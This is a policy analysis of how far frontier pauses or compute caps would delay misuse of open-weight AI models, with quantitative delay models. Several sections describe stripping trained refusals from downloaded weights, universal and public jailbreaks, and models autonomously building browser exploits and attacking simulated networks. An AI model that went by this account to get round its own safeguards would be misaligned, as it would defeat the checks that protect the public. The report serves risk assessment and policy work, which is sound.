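Sanderson and colleagues conclude that research could continue to improve models even if everyone's compute stopped growing, but their results only partly support this. The combined saving from the supposedly compute-independent methods fell by almost half when the model doubled in size, so it might be very small at the frontier. They tested only two sizes and stopped the runs after about a twelfth of the usual number of steps, so the experiment can't show whether that trend continues.

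Their review of older research fits better with Gundlach and colleagues' findings. The largest reductions in compute came from compute-dependent advances. The transformer cut the compute needed by a factor of 20 to 50, and mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the model for each token, cut it by a factor of 7 to 11. DeepSeek-V3, which combined several such methods, took 2.8 million chip-hours to train, while Llama 3.1-405B took 30.8 million on better chips and performed no better. Export controls on chips had not stopped DeepSeek from improving its methods, though it still had far more hardware than a strict cap would allow.

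The history of the transformer shows how Barnett and Gundlach can both be right. A few people with eight chips could invent it, but it became very valuable only when companies used it in training runs thousands of times larger. A cap would still allow many such inventions but block most of their benefits. It would also make the good ones harder to recognise. Epoch AI cites Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas look good in small runs and then fail in large ones.

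A frontier pause would slow the fall in required compute less than a cap on compute would. Followers and academics could still run large experiments, and the paused companies might use their spare chips for small ones. For the hospital attack, a suitable model to distill from already exists. A calculation should therefore keep a rate of about tenfold a year for existing capabilities, with or without a frontier pause, and test rates from twofold to fiftyfold. For capabilities that no model has reached, threefold is more reasonable, because the estimates that exclude distillation mostly lie between about twofold and sixfold. Under a cap on compute, the rate could be closer to twofold, but the evidence for that comes from very small runs.

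### Whether AI systems could keep the research going

A pause on training would leave existing models running, and developers already use them for research. Claude writes most of Anthropic's new code, but more code doesn't necessarily reduce the compute needed for training, because someone still has to find a better method and use chips to test it.

Researchers often describe the possible effect with a number, *r*. Each time the total research effort to date doubles, training becomes 2^*r* times as efficient. If *r* is greater than 1, AI systems that do research could improve their successors quickly enough for progress to keep accelerating, but if it is less than 1, the acceleration dies out. Published estimates of *r* include values above and below 1.

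Epoch AI identifies two errors in these estimates, with opposite effects on *r*. Some assume that efficiency has grown only threefold a year, and using tenfold instead would raise *r* several times. But they also credit researchers with savings that came from larger training runs, which makes *r* look too high. Ho thinks compute shortages will probably prevent runaway progress, but sees about a 15% chance of efficiency improving 100,000-fold in a year.

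A frontier pause would interrupt this process at the leading companies, though making their existing models more efficient would let them run more copies on the same chips. Followers outside the pause could still train stronger models with methods they discovered or copied, so the process might restart among them.

Existing models may be most helpful in improving training data. Patel and Han cite the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt's remark that many past improvements in data came from a kind of experiment an automated researcher could run, training small models on different selections of text to see which does best. Such experiments would fit under almost any compute cap. Some skills need data that nobody has collected, such as records of people doing a particular job, and gathering it could take years. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concludes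 that data shortages would slow AI-driven progress but not stop it.

This matters most for a broad pause that restricts research. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett argues that governments would probably need such restrictions to hold AI back for more than a few months. MIRI's plan to track human researchers would be far less effective if AI systems could do their work. A model that takes 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on a few, and one country can't prove to another that it has deleted every copy. If the model's weights were public, inspectors would have to watch every small cluster that could run it.

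## What already released models allow

During a pause, people would still have the models they had already downloaded. How much misuse a pause could prevent therefore depends on what those models can already do and how much more people can get them to do.

### Why nobody can recall a published model

Each copy of a published model runs without contacting the developer, so the developer can't see who has it, what they ask of it or how they have changed it. The developer can publish a safer version later, but the old one keeps working.

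A company with a closed model can still fix its safeguards after release. According to The Next Web, the non-profit FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to do almost anything it would normally refuse, when it tested two closed models, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.5. Google and xAI can each block such prompts for all their users at once, but Z.ai can't do that for people who run GLM-5.3 themselves.

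A developer's last chance to prevent misuse of an open-weight model is before it publishes the weights. According to Axios, Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks in August 2026 to test the model and strengthen its safeguards. During that time, only selected security partners had access. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this with OpenAI and Anthropic, which permanently require organisations to register before they can use the models most capable of attacks. The two weeks may have helped Z.ai's partners fix some flaws, but everyone else then got the same model.

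### How long trained refusals last

Z.ai's safeguards for GLM-5.3 include systems that screen risky requests, monitoring of the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks, according to Reuters reporters Baptista and Chen. The screening and monitoring run on Z.ai's own computers, so the training is the only one of these safeguards that people get when they download the weights.

Developers usually teach refusal late in training, by rewarding the model for declining harmful requests. This changes the model's responses but leaves most of its knowledge intact. Someone with the weights can therefore remove the refusals with a little more training, which AISI describes as often easy.

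Researchers have tried to make refusals harder to remove, with little success. Casper (2025), an MIT researcher who works on safeguards, says in the talk *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* that the best methods for protecting a finished model withstand a few dozen steps of hostile training, or perhaps a couple of hundred. A step is one small adjustment to the model's weights, and ordinary training runs have many thousands.

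Most people who want an unrestricted model don't have to alter one themselves. Casper searched the Hugging Face website for two common labels and found about 7,000 models that users had deliberately trained to have no safeguards. Many are probably variants of the same few models or too weak to help with a serious attack, but removing safeguards is clearly routine.

Models' refusals also have gaps before anyone tampers with them. GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's hacking or biology tasks, but it refused most of the 30 hacking requests from CAISI that each stated a malicious purpose, even when CAISI used a public jailbreak. It refused none of ten tasks that involved building working attacks without an openly malicious purpose.

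An attacker can leave the harmful purpose out of a request. Defenders make the same requests for good reasons, so a model trained to refuse them all would be useless for security work. Companies with closed models can get around this by checking who is asking, but nobody can check who is using a model that has been downloaded.

Fasano and colleagues also found a difference between open and closed models. The simple techniques that usually got past GLM-5.3's safeguards never worked on Claude models with their safeguards switched on. Anthropic was testing its own product, but the result fits what CAISI found.

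### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Keeping dangerous material out of the training data gives more durable protection. Casper describes how researchers from EleutherAI, AISI and Oxford removed text related to biological hazards before training a model. The model resisted harmful retraining about ten times better than models protected by the earlier methods. Anyone who wants to misuse such a model has to train it on the missing subject, which takes much more work than removing its refusals.

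Casper calls filtering dangerous text out of training data a proof of concept. It is hard to filter a huge collection of text without missing dangerous passages or removing harmless ones, and researchers don't understand well how training data affects what a model can do. Filtering also can't stop a user from giving the model the missing material.

Filtering training data probably works better for biology than for hacking. A model trained without most writing about dangerous pathogens can still be useful to nearly everyone, whereas hacking relies on the same knowledge as ordinary programming. Alibaba and Tencent, which say they are reducing the hacking abilities of their advanced models, have therefore taken on the harder problem. Filtering has to happen before training, so it doesn't affect models that people already have.

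### How criminals use open-weight models

The most firmly established misuse of open models is making sexual images of children. This needs no frontier capability, so a pause on stronger models would not affect it. Casper cites the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, which finds that people who make these images with AI prefer open-source models because they work offline, where moderation and detection are unlikely.

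Evidence on hacking is more recent. Nine days after Z.ai published GLM-5.2 in June 2026, Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) quoted a security consultant who had seen people in Russian-language forums discussing how easy the model was to jailbreak for hacking. In July, Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) reported that underground markets were selling jailbroken models and AI hacking services, and that hackers were becoming more comfortable using AI in their existing methods. These reports show that criminals were interested in using AI for hacking, but not that they had succeeded.

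By November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) was warning of a rise in AI-assisted attacks across several sectors since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers were using software designed for authorised security testing, which lets a model plan and carry out an attack. They ran it with "cheap, capable open models" or with access to closed models bought from illegal resellers.

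The NCSC added that these attackers exploited no new weaknesses, and that the tools gave a typical attacker no new capability. AI made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent.

The NCSC didn't say how many attackers used open models and how many went through resellers, so this evidence doesn't show how much open models contributed. Earlier in November, Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that experts had not yet seen exploitation rise in line with the surge in newly discovered flaws. The increase may therefore still be small compared with the number of flaws available.

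A frontier pause would not affect either source of these attacks. The open models are already public, and the resellers could keep selling access to existing closed models as long as the paused companies offered them.

### What GLM-5.3 did to Firefox

A controlled experiment gives a better idea of what one downloadable model can do. When Mozilla fixes a security flaw in its Firefox browser, it publishes the corrected code before the update reaches users. An attacker can study the correction to find the flaw, then attack people who don't have the update yet. This used to take a lot of time and expertise.

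*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports a test of GLM-5.3 on this task. For all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October, the model built a web page that could read files from a visitor's computer without the visitor clicking anything. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computation. The model had up to 48 hours for each, and its fastest attempt took 12 hours.

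The low price excludes preparation. Ament and colleagues, who did the study for Epoch AI, spent over $100,000 in total on the Firefox work, including preliminary tests and a realistic offline environment. A lone criminal might not manage that, but a group that did could then produce each new attack cheaply. The attacks on the most recent versions also relied on a second, unpublished flaw, which Ament and colleagues reported to Mozilla. Mozilla fixed it on 27 October, which should make such attacks harder.

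Ament and colleagues also spent about $100,000 trying similar attacks on Google Chrome, and all failed. GLM-5.3 therefore can't break into every browser, though they warn that better prompts or a stronger open-weight model might succeed against Chrome.

No safeguard stopped the experiment. Most people don't have the servers to run such a large model, so they pay a hosting company, which could in principle refuse harmful work. But neither Z.ai nor any other provider blocked the researchers. They had described the task as a security exercise, and a criminal could describe it the same way.

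The experiment also means that fixing a flaw can put users at risk until they get the update. Firefox and Chrome now release updates every week, but GLM-5.3 needed less than two days.

Closed models could already do this kind of work. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview built 8 working attacks from 18 recent Firefox fixes. It also used 21 fixes to the core of Windows, whose source code isn't public, to build 8 attacks that gave it full control of a Windows computer. The two Firefox results aren't directly comparable, because Anthropic counted individual fixes and Ament and colleagues counted whole releases. Ament and colleagues haven't tested open-weight models on programs without public code, but they expect this threat to grow as open-weight models improve.

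### Whether an open-weight model has matched Mythos Preview

GLM-5.3 comes very close to Mythos Preview at building attacks from known flaws. On ExploitBench, the set of tasks on Chrome's code, CAISI measured 57.2% for Mythos Preview and 21.4% for GLM-5.2. *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3, Edging Past Western Rivals* (2026) reports Z.ai's figure of 54.4% for GLM-5.3. CAISI ran its own version of the test, so the roughly three-point gap between its score for Mythos Preview and Z.ai's score for GLM-5.3 means little.

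日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) reports that Japan's AI Safety Institute found GLM-5.3 more than twice as capable as its predecessor at writing attack code. This is consistent with Anthropic's tests, in which GLM-5.3 built almost as many complete attacks as Mythos Preview.

ExploitBench scores are harder to compare across models because successes don't always use the flaw that the task intended. noze's *GLM-5.3* reports that the share that did ranged from 36.4% to 83.1%, depending on the model. The other successes still matter to defenders, since an attacker can use any flaw that works. noze also cites a larger test, ExploitGym, in which GLM-5.3 solved only 105 of 869 tasks with a two-hour budget.

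GLM-5.3 is weaker when it has to carry out a whole operation. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that the model completed 3 of Irregular's 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once. That is the best result Irregular has recorded for an openly available model, but the leading closed models do better. GLM-5.3 also scored below Mythos Preview on the broader cyber index that Barry used.

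An open-weight model has roughly matched Mythos Preview at one important skill, but none had clearly matched it overall by the end of October. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro may have come closer since then. Ament and colleagues wrote that its weights were due in early November and that early results suggested it might be stronger than GLM-5.3 at this kind of work.

### How published weights gain abilities

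Tests at release measure what a model can do with the training, tools and computation it has at the time, but people can later improve all three.

GLM-5.3 is the best evidence of what further training can add. According to noze, Z.ai says the model has the same base as GLM-5.2 and that every gain came from post-training, the later training that refines a model. Z.ai trained it on hacking tasks in controlled environments.

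So GLM-5.2, which had built no complete attacks in Anthropic's tests, needed only one more round of training to nearly match Mythos Preview at building them. Z.ai had advantages over a gang, including its staff, chips and a large stock of practice tasks that a computer can mark. But another company or a government could do something similar with the published weights. A frontier pause wouldn't stop them, and a cap on the size of new training runs might not either, unless it also covered further training of existing models.

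Better tools can improve a model without changing its weights. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) gives two reasons for its engineers' sudden success at finding flaws. The models had become much more capable, and the engineers had become much better at steering them, running them at scale and combining them to filter out false alarms. Mozilla didn't measure the two effects separately. Attackers also benefit from tools, such as the testing software in the NCSC's warning. Once somebody has written such software, anyone can use it with an old model.

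Finally, users can spend more on computation. One way is to let the model work for longer. In the Lyptus tests, five times as many tokens more than tripled the length of the tasks that one closed model could handle. Another is to try again. If a model succeeds with probability *p* on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

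Kimi K3 completed the whole attack on AISI's simulated company network in one run out of ten. If its true success rate is 10%, the chance of at least one success is 65% in ten attempts and 88% in twenty. Open-weight models make repeated attempts affordable. On tasks that both models solved every time, AISI paid $12.50 per task with Claude Opus 4.5 and $0.28 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so one attempt with the closed model cost as much as about 45 with the open one.

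If a model lacks a skill that the task requires, *p* is zero and more attempts don't help. Failed attempts on a real network can also alert its owners, but someone building an attack on their own computer can fail a hundred times without anyone noticing. More computation therefore helps most with building attacks, which open-weight models already do best.

A test on the day of release gives only a minimum for what people will eventually do with a model's weights, and the actual level can be far higher.

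### What only closed models have done so far

On 1 December 2026 AISI reported that two closed models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had solved its hardest simulated network, Zero Energy. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* notes that the network's designers had not planted any flaw for an attacker to find. Both models succeeded without human help in every run they completed, and a typical run with GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168.

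AISI had turned the models' safeguards off. No defenders were watching the network, and a mistake in the setup gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended. A real company with an alert security team would be harder to attack. Even so, the NCSC called the result "a significant step up in cyber capability" and advised organisations to expose less of their systems to the internet and to install fixes within hours.

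GLM-5.3 probably could not do the same. An earlier closed model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never solved Zero Energy, and Axios reports that GLM-5.3 scored below GPT-5.6 Sol on ExploitBench. The findings about weaknesses in widely used cryptography that Anthropic and OpenAI announced four days later also came from unreleased closed models.

A frontier pause starting now would be too late to stop closed models from gaining the ability to break into a hardened network unaided. It could still delay followers in copying that ability, but mainly if it came with restrictions on who can use and distil the existing models. A broad pause that also covered followers would delay them much more.

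### Biology

For biology, there is more evidence on whether open-weight models will answer than on whether their answers would help. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than American models did, though less often than the other Chinese models it tested. Public jailbreaks often made the answers less detailed. SaferAI put GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on hacking and biology tasks.

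CAISI didn't check whether the answers were accurate, and a novice with accurate instructions may still fail to carry them out in the laboratory. GLM-5.2's answers are therefore cause for concern, but weak evidence that the model could enable an attack.

Any biological knowledge GLM-5.2 has is now permanently public. A pause could still be useful if more capable models would give much better practical help with misuse. Developers could use the time to learn how to filter biological hazards out of the next generation of open-weight models, since filtering seems to work best in biology. But a frontier pause wouldn't require developers behind the frontier to filter their models.

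### Where a pause comes too late

Even a complete halt to AI development would come too late to prevent several kinds of misuse. People already have models without safeguards, models that make illegal images, and models that can automate familiar attacks on poorly protected computers. One released model turned published fixes for a major browser into working attacks. Better tools and more computation will make these models more useful to attackers during any pause.

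Whether the hospital attack belongs on this list depends on how well the hospital is defended. Kimi K3 has completed an attack on a simulated company network that nobody was defending, so a persistent attacker could probably use it today to break into a hospital with old software and no security staff. A hospital that installs fixes quickly and monitors its network is probably still safe from open-weight models working alone. But GPT-6.2 Astra might get in, so that hospital may be safe only until an open-weight model catches up, and a frontier pause would do little to delay that.

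No model, open or closed, can yet carry out the bank attack, so a pause could delay it. Further training makes this less certain, because some models that people have already downloaded may have as much room to improve as GLM-5.2 had. A pause is most likely to delay attacks that need both a much stronger base model and long, unaided work inside a defended network, because published models are furthest behind in those two respects.

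## Calculating the delay from different pauses

The estimates of how far followers trail and how fast they might advance can be combined into a rough number of months. The model below is an original illustration, not a published forecast. It measures capability in months of normal progress, so a capability twelve months away is one that the leading developers would reach in a year if nobody paused. The letters have these meanings from now on:

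- *L* is the open-weight lag in months.
- *d* is the normal progress, in months, between today's frontier and the dangerous capability. It is negative if a closed model already has the capability.
- *H* is the length of the pause in months.
- *r* is the followers' pace while they catch up with the paused frontier, as a share of the normal pace.
- *q* is their pace after they draw level, also as a share of the normal pace.

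Without a pause, an open-weight model reaches the capability in month *d* + *L*. During a pause, followers draw level with the frontier in month *L*/*r* and then go on at pace *q*. When the pause ends, everyone returns to the normal pace. If followers have drawn level by then but not reached the capability, the delay is

*H* − *L* − *q* × (*H* − *L*/*r*),

which is the length of the pause minus the progress followers made during it. If they haven't even drawn level, the delay is (1 − *r*) × *H*. If they reach a new capability while the pause is still on, the delay no longer depends on *H*. It is

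*L* × (1/*r* − 1) + *d* × (1/*q* − 1).

### Worked cases

Suppose followers lag the frontier by four months, the low end of the measured range for hacking, and the frontier is a year from the capability when a two-year pause begins. Suppose also that followers catch up at half their normal pace and then advance at a quarter of it. They reach the paused frontier in month 8 and make four months of normal progress over the remaining 16 months, so they are eight months short when the pause ends. They then return to their normal pace and reach the capability in month 32 instead of month 16, which means the 24-month pause has delayed misuse by 16 months.

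If followers return to the normal pace as soon as they catch up (*q* = 1), they reach the capability in month 20, before the pause ends. The delay is only four months, all of it because they catch up more slowly.

Suppose a closed model gained the capability two months ago (*d* = −2) and followers can copy it at full speed (*r* = 1). They publish an equally capable model in month 2 with or without the pause, so the delay is zero.

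A broad pause that stopped the followers (*r* = *q* = 0) would give the full 24 months of delay for any capability that no published model has. The table also includes the bank attack.

| Case | *L* | *d* | *r* | *q* | Arrival without a pause | Arrival with a 24-month pause | Delay in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followers slow down throughout | 4 | 12 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 16 | 32 | 16 |
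| Followers slow down only until they draw level | 4 | 12 | 0.5 | 1 | 16 | 20 | 4 |
| Bank attack, followers slow down throughout | 8 | 3 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 11 | 25 | 14 |
| Closed model has the capability, followers keep their pace | 4 | −2 | 1 | – | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Closed model has the capability, followers at half pace | 4 | −2 | 0.5 | – | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Broad pause, new capability | 4 | 12 | 0 | 0 | 16 | 40 | 24 |
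| Broad pause, closed model has the capability | 4 | −2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 26 | 24 |
| Published model has the capability | 4 | −4 | any | any | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If a frontier pause ends as soon as the first follower catches up, its length *H* equals *L*/*r*, and it delays misuse by *L* × (1/*r* − 1). If the lag is six months and followers move at half pace, the pause would last a year and delay misuse by six months.

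### Which inputs matter most

The next table starts from the first case, with its delay of 16 months, and changes one input at a time.

| Input | Values tried | Delay in months |
|---|---|---|
| *q*, pace after drawing level | 0 to 1 | 20 down to 4 |
| *H*, length of the pause | 12 to 36 | 7 up to 25 |
| *d*, distance to the capability | −2 to 12 | 2 up to 16 |
| *L*, open-weight lag | 4 to 12 | 16 down to 12 |
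| *r*, pace while catching up | 1/3 to 1 | 17 down to 15 |

Of the factors a government doesn't choose, the delay depends most on how fast the followers advance after they catch up. It also depends heavily on how far the capability is beyond the frontier when that distance is short. With these inputs, the delay grows from four months for a capability at the frontier to 16 months for one four months beyond it. It stays at 16 months for capabilities further away, because they arrive after the pause ends.

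The lag has little effect on the delay, although it is the input researchers have measured most carefully. A longer lag slightly shortens the delay, because followers spend more of the pause catching up, which is faster than breaking new ground. Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* puts the lag at 6 to 18 months. With an 18-month lag, followers moving at half pace would still be behind when a two-year pause ended, and the delay would be 12 months.

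One published estimate lets us work out *r*. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, puts the American lead over China at four to eight months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted, because much of its progress comes from distilling American models and using American algorithms. That implies an *r* between one third and two thirds, so a one-year American pause would delay open-weight misuse by only four to eight months. The group concludes that the United States could pause for at most a year or so before China threatened to overtake it, while an international agreement could gain years or even decades.

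Nobody has measured *q*, because the frontier has never paused, but an economic model of pauses meant to prevent a loss of control allows a rough guess. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) assumes that research speed grows with the square root of the compute spent on it, so four times the compute doubles the speed. A follower with a tenth of the leaders' research compute would then advance at √0.1, or about 0.32, of their pace. This is close to the 0.25 in the first case, but the square root is an assumption in a scenario, and it describes companies that differ only in compute. The follower would also keep buying chips. If it quadrupled its compute in a year, its pace would double, so *q* should be higher for a long pause than for a short one.

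### When the pause ends

In the model, everyone returns to the normal pace after the pause. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* describes this as one of two simple possibilities. In the other, a developer quickly catches up after the pause to the point it would have reached without one. AI Impacts expects the truth to be somewhere in between.

If the leaders caught up completely in the first case, they could train the dangerous model as soon as the pause ended in month 24. Followers would match it four months later, in month 28, so the delay would fall from 16 months to 12.

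Some catching up can be expected because, as *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) puts it, installed compute keeps growing whatever the lab does. In Gan's scenario, compute doubles every six months, so a lab that starts a year late could repeat its old path with an eighth of its compute instead of half. If it still used half, it would progress faster than before. On Gan's assumptions, a leader resuming after two years would make twelve months of normal progress in a little under four months. The closed model would then arrive in about month 28 and the open-weight one in month 32, the same date as in the simple model.

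The simple model may also overestimate how fast followers progress after the pause. When the pause ends, they are four months ahead of the leaders and have nobody to learn from. If they could get no further until the leaders had adopted the followers' published model, resumed at the old pace and reached the capability first, the open-weight version would arrive in month 36, a delay of 20 months. The way the pause ends could therefore change the delay by about four months in either direction.

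### How long a compute cap holds

A compute cap needs a different formula, because developers can keep training up to the limit. Suppose a dangerous capability needs *k* times as much compute as the cap allows, and the compute it needs falls *g*-fold each year. The cap holds for

ln(*k*) / ln(*g*) years.

For a capability that requires ten times the capped compute, the delay is about 2.1 years if the required compute falls threefold a year, one year if it falls tenfold, and nine months if it falls twentyfold. Making the cap ten times stricter would add only the same delay again.

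The cap might also slow research. If each saving took twice as long to find, the cap would hold for twice as long. (Halving the rate in this sense turns a tenfold yearly fall into a 3.2-fold one, not a fivefold one.)

A cap delays a capability by less time than the cap holds, because developers would have needed some time to reach the capability anyway. Suppose the cap equals the largest training run to date, and that runs would otherwise grow *c*-fold a year. Without the cap, developers would reach the capability after ln(*k*) / ln(*g* × *c*) years. The table uses *k* = 10 and fourfold yearly growth in compute, as in Gan's scenario. The last column assumes that the cap halves the rate of progress.

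| Yearly fall in compute needed | Arrival without a cap | Cap holds for | Delay | Delay if the cap halves the rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 11 months | 25 months | 14 months | 39 months |
| 10-fold | 7 months | 12 months | 5 months | 17 months |
| 20-fold | 6 months | 9 months | 3 months | 12 months |

These dates are for the first developer to train such a model. An open-weight version would come later, but if the lag is the same with and without the cap, the delay doesn't change. The delay depends on how fast training runs would have grown without the cap. If they were hardly growing, as Epoch AI reported for the year before its 2026 estimate, a cap at today's largest run would cause very little delay.

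For a capability that no model has yet, *g* has to be the slower rate without distillation, about threefold a year. The faster catch-up rates apply only to capabilities that a closed model has already reached. For those, the delay is the time the cap keeps the capability out of reach minus the time a follower would otherwise have needed to reach it. If the compute needed falls tenfold a year and a follower is six months away, a cap at a tenth of the compute needed today would hold for a year and cause a delay of six months.

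### Published estimates for compute limits

CNAS's *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation* (2024) makes the closest published calculation. It uses Ho and colleagues' older halving time of 8.4 months, so a tenfold fall takes 2.33 years. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives a similar example: a model that took 10,000 H100 chips to train in 2022 would take about 1,000 two years later. This example relies on the same estimate, so its similar result isn't independent evidence.

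CNAS also calculates the delay for developers who can't buy better chips. A frontier model that costs the leaders $10 billion in 2028 would cost these developers $120 billion, because they would need far more of the old chips. Better methods alone would bring the price down to $10 billion after two and a half years, in line with the delay of two to three years that CNAS reports. (CNAS also says the price would fall to $600 million after four years, but at its own rate of progress the figure should be about $2.3 billion.) The delay applies to a whole country's developers, and CNAS assumes that they can still use everyone else's improved methods and that they solve the engineering problems of training on so many old chips.

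Criminals have a limited budget rather than a legal limit on compute, so cheaper chips help them too. If the compute that a dollar buys grows *h*-fold a year, a budget *k* times too small becomes sufficient after

ln(*k*) / (ln *g* + ln *h*) years.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* puts *h* at about 1.3. At that value, a gang with $1 million could afford today's $100 million training run in 3.4 years if the compute needed falls threefold a year, and in 1.8 years if it falls tenfold. A frontier pause would lengthen these times only if it slowed shared research or chip development.

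All of these calculations assume that methods improve at a constant rate even when compute stops growing. CNAS acknowledges that the rate could fall, because researchers use large amounts of compute to find and test ideas, or rise, because they might put more effort into efficiency. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, model the first possibility. They write *A* for the efficiency of methods and *E* for the compute used in experiments, and assume that

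d*A*/d*t* ∝ *A*^(1−*β*) × *E*^*λ*,

where a larger *β* means that each improvement makes the next one harder to find. Since efficiency then depends on experiments, slower growth in compute eventually slows progress in proportion. Under OpenAI's own spending projections, they estimate that models will complete month-long software tasks half the time in 2033, instead of in 2029 as the simple trend suggests. For 80% reliability the difference is seven years.

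Solving their equation with experimental compute held constant changes how long a cap lasts. The formula becomes

(*k*^*β* − 1) / (*β* × ln *g*) years,

where *g* is the yearly fall at the moment the cap begins. With *β* = 1, chosen only as an example, a cap at a tenth of the compute needed would hold for 8.2 years instead of 2.1 if the starting rate were threefold a year.

This is a strong argument for limiting total research compute as well as the size of single runs. If only single runs were capped, companies could still buy more chips and run more small experiments, so the shorter figure is a better estimate of the delay from that kind of cap. Barnett's study of past innovations supports the same conclusion. Whitfill and colleagues base their model on evidence from only two model families, and they exclude the possibility that AI researchers could speed up progress without more compute.

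### Models of pauses with a different aim

Most published models of how long to pause deal with the danger from AI itself. Gan asks whether a regulator can guarantee limits on both the monthly risk of catastrophe and how late each capability arrives. In the main scenario, even a lab that put all its compute into safety research would need at least 17.2 months to make its final model safe enough. Gan allows 30 months for development, made up of the 18 needed at full speed and the 12 months of delay that a rival's progress permits. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks when developing superintelligence would most benefit people alive today.

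In both models, extra time is valuable because AI becomes safer in the meantime. Neither calculates when a criminal could download a dangerous model, and Gan omits the rival's decisions. Pilz and colleagues model how capabilities spread to developers with less money, but their curves show only the order of events, not how many months separate them.

### Jumps, theft and better use of old weights

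The simple model assumes smooth progress, but capabilities can jump, as AISI saw with hacking in April 2026. Nobody knows *d* until a capability appears. In the first case, if a dangerous capability is equally likely to be one month away or twelve, the delay is either 7 months or 16. A government that planned for the average of 11.5 months could be caught unprepared.

Theft matters most for capabilities that closed models already have. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) treats every route to a capability as having a constant chance of success per unit of time, and adds these chances together when there are several independent routes. Suppose a criminal group would wait two years on average for a follower's model, and a pause doubles that to four, a gain of two years. If the group might also steal a closed model, and theft alone would take four years on average, the pause raises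 its expected wait only from 16 months to 24, a gain of eight months.

People can also get more out of weights they have already downloaded, so even a broad pause doesn't bring *r* down to zero. If better tools and further training move old models forward at a fifth of the normal pace, the delay from a 24-month broad pause drops from 24 months to about 19 for the capability a year away. For a capability that a closed model gained two months ago, the delay drops to eight months, because old models have only two months of progress to make up.

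### From delay to harm avoided

A month of delay prevents less harm if attackers can switch to another method, and more if defenders use the month well. Commey's model includes both sides. A group of selected defenders gets a model first, and they have a real head start only if they finish deploying their protection before adversaries obtain a substitute and before the model becomes public. If defenders deploy at a rate of *μ* per year, adversaries find substitutes at a rate of *λ* per year and the public release comes after *τ* years, the probability of this is

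*μ* / (*μ* + *λ*) × (1 − e^(−(*μ* + *λ*) × *τ*)).

Commey's illustrative rates are 2.5 for defenders and 0.95 for adversaries. With a one-year window, defenders succeed about 70% of the time. If a pause halved the rate at which adversaries found substitutes, the defenders' success rate would rise to 80%.

Hospitals would probably take much longer to deploy defenses than software companies. With an average deployment time of two years (*μ* = 0.5), the chance of success would rise only from 26% to 32%. Also keeping the model private for a second year would raise it to 44%, so slow defenders need both a longer window and slower adversaries.

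Commey also finds that restricting a model can help attackers if they obtain substitutes faster than ordinary defenders do. Whether restriction is worthwhile then depends on how many less skilled criminals a public release would enable, how much defenders would achieve with the model, and how bad the irreversible harm could be. Across the ranges of values Commey tried, permanently controlled access was the best policy in 8% to 32% of cases, depending mostly on how wide the ranges were. These percentages aren't probabilities, but they show that the length of a delay is not enough to determine whether restriction is worthwhile. A state that already has its own equivalent model wouldn't be delayed at all, while an unskilled criminal who depends on free downloads might be delayed by the full 16 months.
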